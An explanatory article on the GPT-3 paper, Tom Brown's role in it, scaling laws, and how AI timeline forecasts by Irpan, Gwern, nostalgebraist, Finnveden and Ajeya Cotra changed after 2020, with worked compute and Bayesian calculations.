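# Tom Brown's GPT-3 and the shift in AI timeline forecasts after 2020

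## What GPT-3 showed and what Tom Brown did

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, built it, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described it to the public in May 2020. Tom Brown, the first of the paper's 31 authors, worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

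With 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every word. It did fairly well at many tasks that nobody had trained it for. People who make AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level of ability, have disagreed ever since about how much GPT-3 should change their forecasts. They tend to conflate what the model showed, what people inferred from it, and what changed the forecasts in later years.

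### Predicting the next token

A model like GPT-3 takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in real text. Researchers call the remaining error the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a one in ten chance would have a loss of about 2.3.

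A few months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had found that the loss falls in a very regular way as models grow. The team, which included Brown, trained networks with anywhere from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and fitted curves to the results. When data and training time are not the bottleneck, the curve for size is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

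where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a fitted constant. A formula of this kind is a scaling law. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, which is not much. A hundredfold increase multiplies it by about 0.70. Similar curves hold for the amount of training text and for the amount of computation, where a tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 11 percent. The gains are small, but they kept coming across more than six orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so a laboratory could estimate what a much larger model would achieve before paying for it.

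Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using most of any added computation to make models larger. With ten times the computation, they advised making the model about five times larger and using less than twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, traces the very large models of the period, including GPT-3, to this advice. DeepMind's Chinchilla study superseded that advice in 2022 by giving much more weight to data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that the two teams also counted parameters differently, since Kaplan's left out the layers that encode vocabulary and word position. Loss was still found to fall smoothly with scale, which is the finding that arguments about timelines mostly rely on.

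### The experiment

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. "GPT-3" usually means the largest. Its design was close to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but it had more than a hundred times GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters. The training text also grew, from 40 gigabytes to 570, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

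The cost of a training run is usually given in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter on the way through the network, and working out the adjustments afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes six operations per parameter per token. For the largest model:

6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

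That is nearly fourteen times the figure for the next model down, which had 13 billion parameters.

The team trained models of eight sizes, which let them check whether the scaling law held beyond the range where Kaplan and colleagues had fitted it. It held for another two orders of magnitude of computation, though Brown and colleagues reported perhaps a slight bend in the curve.

They then tested what a lower loss was good for. The standard method in 2020 was fine-tuning, in which engineers train a model further on thousands of labelled examples of a single task. GPT-3 had none of this. The researchers put a handful of worked examples into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and asked for the next answer, while the parameters stayed exactly as they were. This is few-shot learning. (With one example it is one-shot, and with a bare instruction zero-shot.) The few-shot scores, in percent, rose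 steeply with size:

| Test | 125 million parameters | 13 billion | 175 billion | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | 22.0 | 81.3 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 7.0 | 57.5 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| HellaSwag (pick the sensible ending) | 33.5 | 71.3 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| Natural Questions (detailed factual questions) | 1.7 | 21.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |

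GPT-3's three-point lead on TriviaQA is more impressive than it looks, because the earlier system could look things up in 21 million documents and GPT-3 had only its parameters. But fine-tuned systems still led on HellaSwag, Natural Questions and most of the other tests.

In arithmetic tests, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition and 98.9 percent of two-digit subtractions right. With three digits it got 80.2 percent of additions and 94.2 percent of subtractions right, and with four digits only about a quarter of each. To check whether it had memorised the sums, the researchers searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit additions and found 17 of them. Many of the wrong answers also came from failing to carry a one, which looks more like a mistake in calculation than in recall.

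The 13-billion-parameter model, though, solved two-digit problems only about half the time and every other kind less than a tenth of the time. Arithmetic accuracy jumped between the two largest models, while the loss improved smoothly. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted the loss fairly well but badly underestimated the arithmetic accuracy. This complicates timeline forecasting, because forecasters care about abilities and the scaling law is about loss.

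GPT-3 showed almost no ability on some tasks. ANLI tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing scores about 33 percent. The smaller models scored about the same, and GPT-3 scored 36.8, 34.0 and 40.2 percent on the test's three rounds. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent, no better than guessing, while the best fine-tuned system scored 76.1. The team tried several phrasings, and none helped. They suspected that GPT-3 struggled because it processes text in one direction only, while these tasks involve going back to compare two passages.

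The team had meant to remove the test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of them in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they rescored the model on the questions that had no overlap with the training text. The scores on LAMBADA and TriviaQA barely changed, so the headline results look sound. The team marked the results on two other tests, PIQA and Winograd, with an asterisk.

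### What the authors conceded

Brown and colleagues openly acknowledged that GPT-3's longer texts repeated themselves, drifted and sometimes contradicted earlier passages. The model also had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge, and it had needed far more training text than a person encounters in a lifetime. They could not tell whether few-shot learning meant picking up a new task from the examples or recognising one already present in the training text. They guessed that the answer varied by task, since unscrambling words seemed to be learned from the examples while translation was clearly learned in training.

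"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," the GPT-3 paper, predicted that scaling up pure text prediction would eventually run into limits and that another method would have to supplement it. It suggested learning goals from human feedback, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adding images. People who cite the paper to argue that size alone is enough go further than it did. It concluded that very large models "may be an important ingredient in the development of adaptable, general language systems," and it gave no date for general AI.

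### Brown's part, and Brown's reading

Calling GPT-3 Tom Brown's model overstates things a little. Four people share equal credit as first authors: Brown, Benjamin Mann, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Brown worked with six colleagues on the model code, the training infrastructure and the methods for splitting so large a network across many processors. He also helped to run the training experiments, build the tests and write the text. The same statement credits Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, with having "designed and led the research", and credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with the original prediction that a giant model would keep improving. Brown's share, then, was large and mostly engineering. (He also co-wrote a paper with Danny Hernandez on how quickly algorithms become more efficient, which matters for later forecasts.)

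In *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*, from August 2020, Brown (2020) presented the project as a test of three predictions: that loss would keep falling as models grew, that larger models would get more out of the examples in a prompt, and that lower loss would bring better scores on tasks. He thought all three had held up, though the third only for most tasks. Before the run, he had put the chance that the loss would stay on the curve at about 60 percent, and he recalled that the physicists behind the scaling laws were more confident. If one of the people building the model saw about a 40 percent chance of the trend breaking, the result was real news in 2020, even though it may look inevitable now.

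Brown thought the model's expense, dated architecture and poor results on tests like ANLI would take work to fix but looked solvable. He was less hopeful about three other faults. Nobody could explain why the model produced its outputs, it behaved strangely on unfamiliar inputs, and it reproduced the biases in its training text. Brown did not expect GPT-4 to solve these problems. He asked researchers to treat interpretability (working out what happens inside a network) and robustness as public goods, since everyone in the field could use any progress on them.

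When asked, in effect, what the next five to ten years would bring, Brown said he did not know. He urged his listeners to spend two hours writing down their own predictions and what would change their minds. He came closest to a forecast when he said AI would probably "permeate every aspect of our lives" within that period, which predicts how widely people would use AI but leaves open how capable it would be.

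The Lightcone's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), a podcast interview from August 2025, covers the discovery of the scaling laws and Brown's work at Anthropic, where his team oversees what he calls "humanity's largest infrastructure buildout ever". That work involves the kind of expense he had earlier listed among GPT-3's drawbacks. No forecast by Brown of when general AI will arrive has been found.

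In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* recounts. The company made this forecast almost five years after GPT-3, so it isn't good evidence of Brown's views in 2020.

### AGI, TAI and the median forecast

"Powerful AI" is one of several names for the technology whose arrival people are trying to predict. The most common is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions vary, however. The host of a World Economic Forum podcast described AGI as "smarter than humans at just about everything", which is a much more demanding standard. Transformative AI (TAI) is defined by its effects. In her 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the term to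 mean AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster.

Strictly, a timeline gives a probability for each year, but people usually quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A median of 2045 does not mean that the forecaster expects AGI in that year. Forecasters with that median could give AGI a 5 percent or a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2030, which is a large difference for anyone planning around an early arrival.

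Forecast dates are harder to compare when the tests differ. In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, discussed AI timelines on stage at Davos. According to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Amodei thought systems performing at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields could emerge by 2026 or 2027, while Hassabis gave a 50 percent chance of human-level cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. These dates are about three years apart, but Amodei was saying when something could happen, Hassabis was giving a median, and they had different achievements in mind. Some of the gap is real disagreement about AI and some is wording, and we can't tell how much of each from the dates alone.

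The problem is worse for comparisons between AGI and TAI forecasts. An AI could match human experts for years before power plants, laboratories and regulations allowed the economy to grow ten times faster, so one person could hold a median of 2035 for AGI and 2045 for TAI without contradiction. Comparing an AGI forecast one person made in 2019 with a TAI forecast another made in 2021 therefore shows almost nothing about how GPT-3 changed forecasts. Measuring that change requires the same people to answer the same question before and after May 2020.

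## The dispute over whether GPT-3 brought AGI closer

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher interested in robot control, made an AGI forecast in 2015 and revised it in 2020, prompted by GPT-3. Few other people have recorded dated forecasts from both before and after the GPT-3 paper of May 2020. *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up* (Irpan, 2020) defines AGI as any system that matches or exceeds people at 95 percent or more of economically valuable work.

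| Chance of AGI | 2015 forecast | 2020 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | by 2045 | by 2035 |
| 50 percent | by 2050 | by 2045 |
| 90 percent | by 2070 | by 2070 |

Part of the change had nothing to do with any particular model. Irpan's 2015 forecast left five years between the 10 and 50 percent dates and twenty between the 50 and 90 percent dates, a spread Irpan now found absurdly lopsided. Irpan had also underrated how much research tools improve, and had expected the work of labelling data to hold the field back. A model ten times larger needs between 4 and 50 times as much data, depending on the scaling study, but GPT-3 learned from unlabelled web text. Finally, Irpan now credited computation with 65 percent of progress towards AGI, up from 50. That shortens timelines because worldwide demand keeps making chips faster, while new ideas depend on a much smaller research community.

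Irpan called the exact years a gut feeling and wrote that the update came before people began trying GPT-3, and that GPT-3 only prompted the blog post. The paper came out in May and popular demonstrations spread in July, so the paper may still have contributed to the update. Irpan's median moved five years earlier, with GPT-3 as one of several contributors, but Irpan thought GPT-3 alone was no reason for a radical change. Others thought the model justified a much bigger reaction.

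### The case for a large update

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent writer Gwern Branwen made the fullest case that GPT-3 had brought AGI closer. Gwern defended the view that making existing kinds of network much larger is enough, or nearly enough, for general intelligence. Results from models of up to 17 billion parameters, released between GPT-2 and GPT-3, had led Gwern to suspect that the returns to size were shrinking and that growth beyond about 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. But GPT-3 went well past that size, and its loss kept falling at the old rate.

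Few-shot learning impressed Gwern even more, because nobody had designed the network to do it. If making a network larger could produce one unplanned ability, it might produce others. GPT-3 also had an old architecture, read only text, and could take in only a short passage at a time, so engineers had many known ways to improve it. It had cost a few million dollars, a lot for a university department but very little for a government or a large company. Gwern thought budgets of perhaps $10 million to $100 million would buy models with trillions of parameters.

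Gwern relied for dates on a 1998 projection by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers to rival a human brain would become affordable in the 2020s. Most AI experts gave later dates or none, but Gwern gave their assurances little weight because almost none had foreseen what GPT-3 could do.

The speed of growth added to the excitement. In July, Marginal Revolution's *GPT 3 etc* (2020) included a note whose writer calculated that parameters had grown tenfold from GPT to GPT-2 in about eight months, then a hundredfold to GPT-3 in about fourteen. The writer thought GPT-3 could already pass the Turing test and solve general problems in a preliminary way. Growth could continue at that rate only if someone paid for the next model.

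In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones (2020) argued that Google, Facebook and others would start projects 100 times larger than GPT-3, "with timelines measured in months." An overhang is a period when people could already build transformative AI but haven't realized it, so that when someone does build it, the result is far more capable than anyone expected. Jones put GPT-3's cost at about $5 million for computation and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and equipment, so any of them could afford $1 billion for a model 100 times larger. Jones also considered obstacles such as data, networking, chip supply and the price of running the finished model, and doubted that most of them would hold such a project back.

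We can check this against what the companies trained. A hundred times GPT-3's computation is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Five months after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern could find no other model of the same kind with more than 17 billion parameters. In early 2021 Google published a model with many times GPT-3's parameters, but nobody had announced a run with anything close to 100 times its computation. Then in April 2022 came Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, as Lukas Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) records. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives

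6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

or about eight times GPT-3. Jones's prediction had missed by more than a factor of ten, nearly two years on.

Nine months after the post, Jones called it "pretty 'shrill'" and conceded that convincing the people with the budgets was much harder than expected. The money was available, as the post had argued, but the people who controlled it lacked the will to spend it. Gwern had correctly identified this problem in 2020, writing that Google Brain and DeepMind had the chips and the staff but did not believe in scaling as OpenAI's leaders did. To forecast a date for AGI, people who believe that scaling works also need to guess who will pay for it and when.

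### A disappointing paper

Within days of GPT-3's publication, nostalgebraist, a blogger who worked in language processing and ran a chatbot on GPT-2, wrote the best-known attack on it. *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (nostalgebraist, 2020) argued that GPT-2 had already shown the effect of making this kind of network bigger. GPT-3 showed the same effect at a hundred times the size and still did only moderately well on SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language tests. On this view, the progress was real, but anyone following the field should have expected it.

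nostalgebraist also doubted that few-shot learning was learning. If a model picks up a task from the examples in its prompt, more examples should keep helping. On SuperGLUE the score rose when the researchers went from no examples to one, and then stayed nearly flat. nostalgebraist guessed that the researchers pictured a model that learns to add in training and uses the examples only to see that addition is wanted now. Arithmetic seemed a bad way to test that idea. The researchers gave GPT-3 fifty solved sums before each question, but nobody who can add needs fifty, and it is hard to say what the fiftieth conveys that the first forty-nine did not.

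nostalgebraist proposed a better test: make up an operation with its own rules, show the model some examples, and see whether it does about as well as on ordinary addition. A general reasoner should. Brown and colleagues had run something similar with invented words, asking GPT-3 to use "farduddle" in a sentence, and it succeeded every time. But they tried only six words, while they measured dozens of duller tasks in detail. nostalgebraist found this baffling, and it is a fair complaint.

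In the comments below the post, one reader pointed to tests where scores stayed flat through the smaller models and then jumped at 175 billion parameters, and suggested that the remaining flat ones might jump later. nostalgebraist thought the same graphs showed noise. On WiC, the word-meaning test where GPT-3 had done no better than guessing, nostalgebraist thought the gap to fine-tuned systems was unlikely to close. Another commenter then reported that Matt Brockman had closed half of it just by rewording the prompt. This weakens the sceptical case on other tests too, because a flat line on a graph can reflect poor prompts as well as a model's limits.

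In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticism, including the doubts about few-shot learning, but withdrew a few points. One was the assumption that nobody would rely on prompting when fine-tuning worked better. OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3 for use through prompting. nostalgebraist was never simply a sceptic about language models. A follow-up signed nost (2021), *larger language models may disappoint you*, complained that nearly everyone was either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough.

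### Would the gains continue?

Gwern and nostalgebraist disagreed partly about how to read the same few graphs. In December 2020, Lukas Finnveden tried to read them more systematically in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. Finnveden took the few-shot scores of all eight models in Brown and colleagues' experiment, sorted the tests into 11 categories, and rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the best achievable result. Finnveden then plotted the scores against the models' loss. Plotting them against size would have been misleading, because all eight models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. That was far more text than was efficient for the small models, so they scored better than their size alone would suggest.

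On this plot, GPT-3's performance was about what the trend from the smaller models suggested. Arithmetic was an exception, and its leap distorted the overall average. Ten of the tests were arithmetic, while categories averaged four or five tests each, so a plain average of all the tests made progress seem to speed up at the end. Most of that speedup disappeared when Finnveden gave every category equal weight. Finnveden suspected that arithmetic is a narrow skill with a trick to it, and that a model that learns the trick soon gets most of the answers right.

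The extrapolation implied that near-perfect scores would require at least three orders of magnitude more computation, costing around $1 billion at 2020 prices. Finnveden thought the increase needed was more likely five or six orders of magnitude, costing $100 billion to $1 trillion, but expected better algorithms and cheaper chips to reduce the cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. A model that good could automate much of customer service and routine assistant work, but it would probably still be much worse than people at many important tasks, and it would not automate most of the economy. Finnveden came away thinking that scale alone was less likely either to produce a huge surprise or to stop working suddenly.

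Later models supported the steady trend. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* (2023) found that scale predicts overall benchmark scores fairly well and single tasks less well. Steep rises, such as the one in GPT-3's arithmetic, are hard to predict using only data from models that still do badly. Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) reported that the scaling curves had still not bent two years after GPT-3.

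Gwern was right that the gains would continue, but not all of them came from size in the way the 2020 essay suggests. After DeepMind's Chinchilla study, Gwern expected parameter counts to stop rising and further gains to come from more training data. Gwern has since scored the 2022 predictions in added notes, and the record is mixed. For example, Gwern had predicted that the largest vision models would become robust to images designed to fool them, but in 2025 marked this unproven, partly because researchers had shifted so heavily to small models.

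### From predicting text to general ability

Gwern argued that if the loss kept falling, the result would be general intelligence and not just a very good autocomplete. He used rough numbers to sketch what a model has to learn at each stage. A program with no knowledge of text needs 8 bits of information to specify each character. Learning how common each letter is brings that down to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. Sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits, and people manage roughly 0.7.

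The remaining errors are rare but hard to fix. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random does less than 0.02 bits per character worse than one that always gets it right, though any reader would notice the difference. Forgetting that a character has died affects the score even less. Gwern argued that to remove the last errors, a model would have to understand causes, other people's beliefs and how the physical world works, since the text depends on all of them. Gwern admitted never having found this argument convincing before. Even if a perfect predictor must be intelligent, building one could take more text than exists or a computer bigger than the universe. GPT-3 made the argument more credible by showing large gains at an affordable price.

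How much further would a model have to go to predict text as well as a person? Gwern worked this out in a forum discussion and repeated it in a footnote to the essay. The starting point is the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

where C is training computation in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of 1.73. Gwern guessed that people would score about half that, or 0.86, and solving for C gives 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation. The arithmetic holds up, but the answer is very sensitive to the human score. Exactly half of GPT-3's loss is nearer 0.867, and that small difference in rounding lowers the answer to 1.9 million. If the guess about people is off by 10 percent, the answer changes by a factor of seven or more.

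Gwern turned the 2.2 million into two dates:

- **If computation kept growing.** The computation in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months. Gwern counted 22 doublings and arrived at 2027. It is closer to 21, which takes six years and gives 2026.
- **If costs kept falling.** At GPT-3's price of $5 million, 2.2 million times the computation costs about $11 trillion. Gwern took the cost of a fixed level of performance to halve every 16 months, from the paper Brown wrote with Danny Hernandez. Bringing the bill down to $1 billion then takes 13 or 14 halvings, or about 18 years, which gives 2038.

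Gwern called the extrapolation irresponsible and offered the earlier date mostly as a reason to expect the 3.4-month trend to break. The trend broke quickly. PaLM, the largest model of April 2022, used eight times GPT-3's computation, instead of the roughly ninety times that the trend implied. The 2038 date doesn't depend on that trend, but it does assume that someone would pay $1 billion.

Both dates also depend on the curve holding across six more orders of magnitude, but Finnveden explained that the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues start to contradict each other at around a trillion parameters. The human score is a guess based on little evidence. OpenAI had published a human figure for one test, LAMBADA, but Gwern could find no source for it. A model could also match people at predicting the next word purely by memorizing facts and phrases while remaining worse at planning, or it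 could become transformative well before it matched them. The calculation helps show which assumptions matter, but neither year is reliable enough to plan around.

Gwern's essay also overstated GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2. It gave GPT-2's loss as 3.3 and concluded that GPT-3 had halved it. But the 3.3 is in bits, while GPT-3's 1.73 uses natural logarithms, as in the definition of loss given earlier. In the same units GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so GPT-3 cut it by roughly a quarter. The correction helps Gwern's case, because by the same curve another thousandfold increase in computation would cut the loss by 28 percent, about as much as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

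Other forecasters also used the loss to estimate timelines. Epoch AI's *Direct approach* estimated from it how much computation transformative AI might need, and described the result as a "speculative yet educated guess".

The systems built since GPT-3 do not fully settle the dispute. In 2020 Gwern asked whether discussion would soon turn to models a hundred times larger, trained on video and images as well as text, with extra supervised training, at the core of agents that learn by reward across thousands of tasks. An editor's note from October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes." Prediction turned out to be a foundation for much more general systems, and people who saw GPT-3 as a dead end were wrong. But those systems also learn by reward and from human feedback, two of the additions that Brown and colleagues had suggested. It is much less clear whether prediction alone would have been enough, because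 the leading laboratories stopped relying on it alone.

### Was anyone entitled to be surprised?

A result that someone fully expected gives that person no reason to change a forecast. This was the core of nostalgebraist's position, since bigger models had been getting better for years and GPT-3 was one more. Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Write H for the claim that scale is enough for general intelligence, and E for GPT-3's results:

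odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that results like GPT-3's had a 90 percent chance of appearing if scale is enough and a 30 percent chance if it isn't. Someone who thought there was a 20 percent chance that scale is enough should move to 43 percent, while someone who started at 80 percent should move only to 92. The doubter had given the results a 42 percent chance and the believer 78 percent, so the results should surprise the doubter more and change their estimate more.

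If you gave a result probability p beforehand, seeing it can't multiply your belief in anything by more than 1/p. Tom Brown had put the chance that the loss would stay on its curve at about 60 percent, so seeing it happen could raise a 30 percent belief in the scaling hypothesis to 50 percent at most. For someone who had been 95 percent sure of the curve, the same 30 percent belief could rise only to just under 32 percent.

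Some readers of nostalgebraist's post reported how their own estimates had changed. One went from 60 to 90 percent confident that language models could keep scaling up, but only from 20 to 30 percent confident that transformative AI was within five years. By Bayes' rule, this reader treated GPT-3 as six times as likely if scaling would continue as if it wouldn't, but only 1.7 times as likely if transformative AI was that close as if it wasn't. The difference makes sense because transformative AI within five years would require more than continued scaling. Another reader went from below 30 percent to above 60 percent confident that current techniques would lead to superintelligence, which implies a ratio of at least 3.5.

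Whether people should have been surprised by GPT-3 in May 2020 depends on what they expected at the time, not on how later models performed. The available evidence suggests that surprise was reasonable. Brown saw a real chance of failure. Gwern had expected the scaling curve to bend and knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers where the new abilities would appear. nostalgebraist's post had treated it as settled that large models are basically scaled-up small ones, but nostalgebraist later conceded that this "clearly" wasn't a consensus. Later recollections are poor evidence because, by Gwern's account, researchers were already saying half a year after the paper that they had predicted it all along.

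## GPT-3 in Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra did most of the work on *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), her influential report on AI timelines, before GPT-3 existed. She started in about May 2019 and finished the draft in July 2020, a month or two after the GPT-3 paper came out. The report is a good record of what a careful forecaster thought of GPT-3 at the time. It is less useful for measuring how much GPT-3 changed her forecast, because it contains only one forecast, made after GPT-3 came out. Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 research, was one of her two technical advisers, though Cotra warned readers not to take the report as his view.

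In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra explained that she wanted to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive, meaning software that would make the world economy double every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Nobody has built such software, so she used facts about brains and evolution to guess what it would take to train.

### From brains to a date

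The method starts by estimating the FLOP needed to train a transformative model using 2020 techniques. It then projects how much better algorithms will reduce that requirement, how much cheaper hardware will get, and how much more developers will be willing to spend. TAI becomes possible in the year when someone can afford the computation. Cotra expressed the initial requirement as a probability distribution, so the result is a probability for each year. She also assumed an 80 percent chance that scaling up 2020 techniques would work with a large but not astronomical amount of computation.

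The projections matter a great deal because the starting costs are so high. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020. At that price, GPT-3 would cost about $3 million, while a training run of 10^31 FLOP, one of her lower estimates, would cost $100 trillion, more than the world's economic output that year.

She estimated the requirement with this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × D

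F is the computation the model does per second when it runs at human speed. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of seconds of experience, also at human speed, that the model needs to get one useful training signal. D is the total number of those signals, or data points, that it needs.

For F, Cotra assumed that the human brain does about 10^15 FLOP per second and that a transformative model would need ten times as much. D depends on the number of parameters, since larger models need more data. She estimated that number from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, and centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 1,700 times fewer than her central estimate.

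The horizon length, H, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. GPT-3 gets a training signal after every token, or roughly every second. A model that spends the equivalent of two years writing a novel and then gets a single grade has a horizon of two years. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Because H multiplies the other factors in the estimate, raising it from a second to a year increases the compute needed for training about thirty million times.

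She split this range into three hypotheses and added three others:

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Median FLOP | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes while growing up | 10^28 | 4.5 |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, signal about every 32 seconds | 10^31 | 7.5 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, long horizon | 3 × 10^33 | 10 |
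| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, signal about every 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 11 |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, signal about once a year | 10^38 | 14.5 |
| Evolution | All the computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 17.5 |

The last column comes from dividing each median by GPT-3's 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The short-horizon median is about 32 million times GPT-3, and the long-horizon median about 320 trillion times. (The medians come from combining whole probability distributions, so multiplying the central values of F, H and D does not reproduce them exactly.)

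The lifetime anchor looks implausible when compared with GPT-3. A brain doing 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP in total. That is only about three times the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3, which was nowhere near an adult human in ability. Cotra doubted this anchor anyway. She raised its median to 10^27 FLOP to allow for the cruder design of artificial networks, and then to 10^28 because she thought the lowest totals unlikely.

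### What Cotra took from GPT-3

Cotra cited GPT-3 mainly to show how inefficiently machines learn. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Its training data included far more text on almost every topic than any human has read, yet it was still much less useful than a human in virtually every job that relies on language. She blamed gradient descent, the standard training method, which applies the same kind of small correction after every piece of data, whereas a person can reason about what a new fact implies.

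Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, either to replace workers who learn on the job or to do original research. If gradient descent cannot teach skills this efficiently, developers might use it to train a model that has its own, better way of learning. She suspected that this process, called meta-learning, needs a long horizon. It can take months to find out which of two animals learns better, and in evolution, generations were long enough for such differences to show.

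Cotra called GPT-3's few-shot learning impressive but did not count it as this ability. As far as she could tell, a person would know how to do nearly all of GPT-3's tasks from the description alone and would finish each in under a minute. Success on such tasks shows that a model can recognise what someone wants, but not that it can learn an unfamiliar skill over hours of practice. nostalgebraist had doubted few-shot learning for a similar reason.

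Her example of a real test was learning a new video game as fast as a person does. She guessed that this would take a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with at least 3 billion parameters and a horizon of one hour. The formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million. (The printed calculation has 10^11 in place of the parameter count, but the total is right for 3 billion.) GPT-3 had nearly sixty times that many parameters. On this account, it was big enough to learn how to learn but lacked training on tasks that take an hour.

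Cotra thought short-horizon models could automate or greatly speed up more than 5 percent of economically valuable work. For customer service, she suggested training a model on web text, then on call transcripts, and then improving it with human ratings, which is close to how companies later built chatbots. She also listed ways to avoid long-horizon training, such as rewarding actions that people expect to help later, or having a model learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together.

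The people Cotra talked to disagreed about how much a model could learn from prediction. Some thought it would learn nearly everything it needed that way, so that once it had good general concepts, it would need only a little extra training for longer tasks. Others thought that even if long tasks made up just 1 percent of the training data, they would take far more compute than everything else. Cotra began closer to the second group and ended up unsure.

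A toy model in the report shows how strongly the effective horizon depends on the mix of training data. In the model, a developer gives a fixed share of the data to skills that play out over a second, the same share of the remainder to skills ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. With a share of 80 percent, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. With 20 percent, it is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute. Nobody in 2020 could measure that share, and GPT-3's results could not settle it because all its training was on short-horizon tasks.

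### The 2022 revision

Two years later, Cotra shortened her timeline in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022). Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* that her median date was now ten years earlier.

| Forecast of TAI | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent chance by | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 50 percent chance by | about 2050 | about 2040 |
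| 60 percent chance by | about 2064 | about 2050 |
| Chance by 2036 | 15 percent | 35 percent |

Cotra calculated that, under Bayes' rule, the last row implies she was treating everything she had learned or thought through since 2020 as about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. She also expected the numbers to be volatile, and they look rough. One reader noticed that she gave TAI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2026 but only another 5 percent for 2026 to 2030.

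Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance. The first was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. Now she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon produce systems that could do the rest.

The second reason followed from the first. Models that write code for AI research can learn from huge amounts of existing code, and their work stays close to what they were trained on. They might not need to learn new skills efficiently, and so might not need a long horizon. Cotra had changed her mind about whether the first transformative models would need that ability, but she was no more impressed by few-shot learning than before. She repeated that a bilingual person would immediately understand the task from two examples of translation,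 so a model that does the same gives little evidence that it can learn something new.

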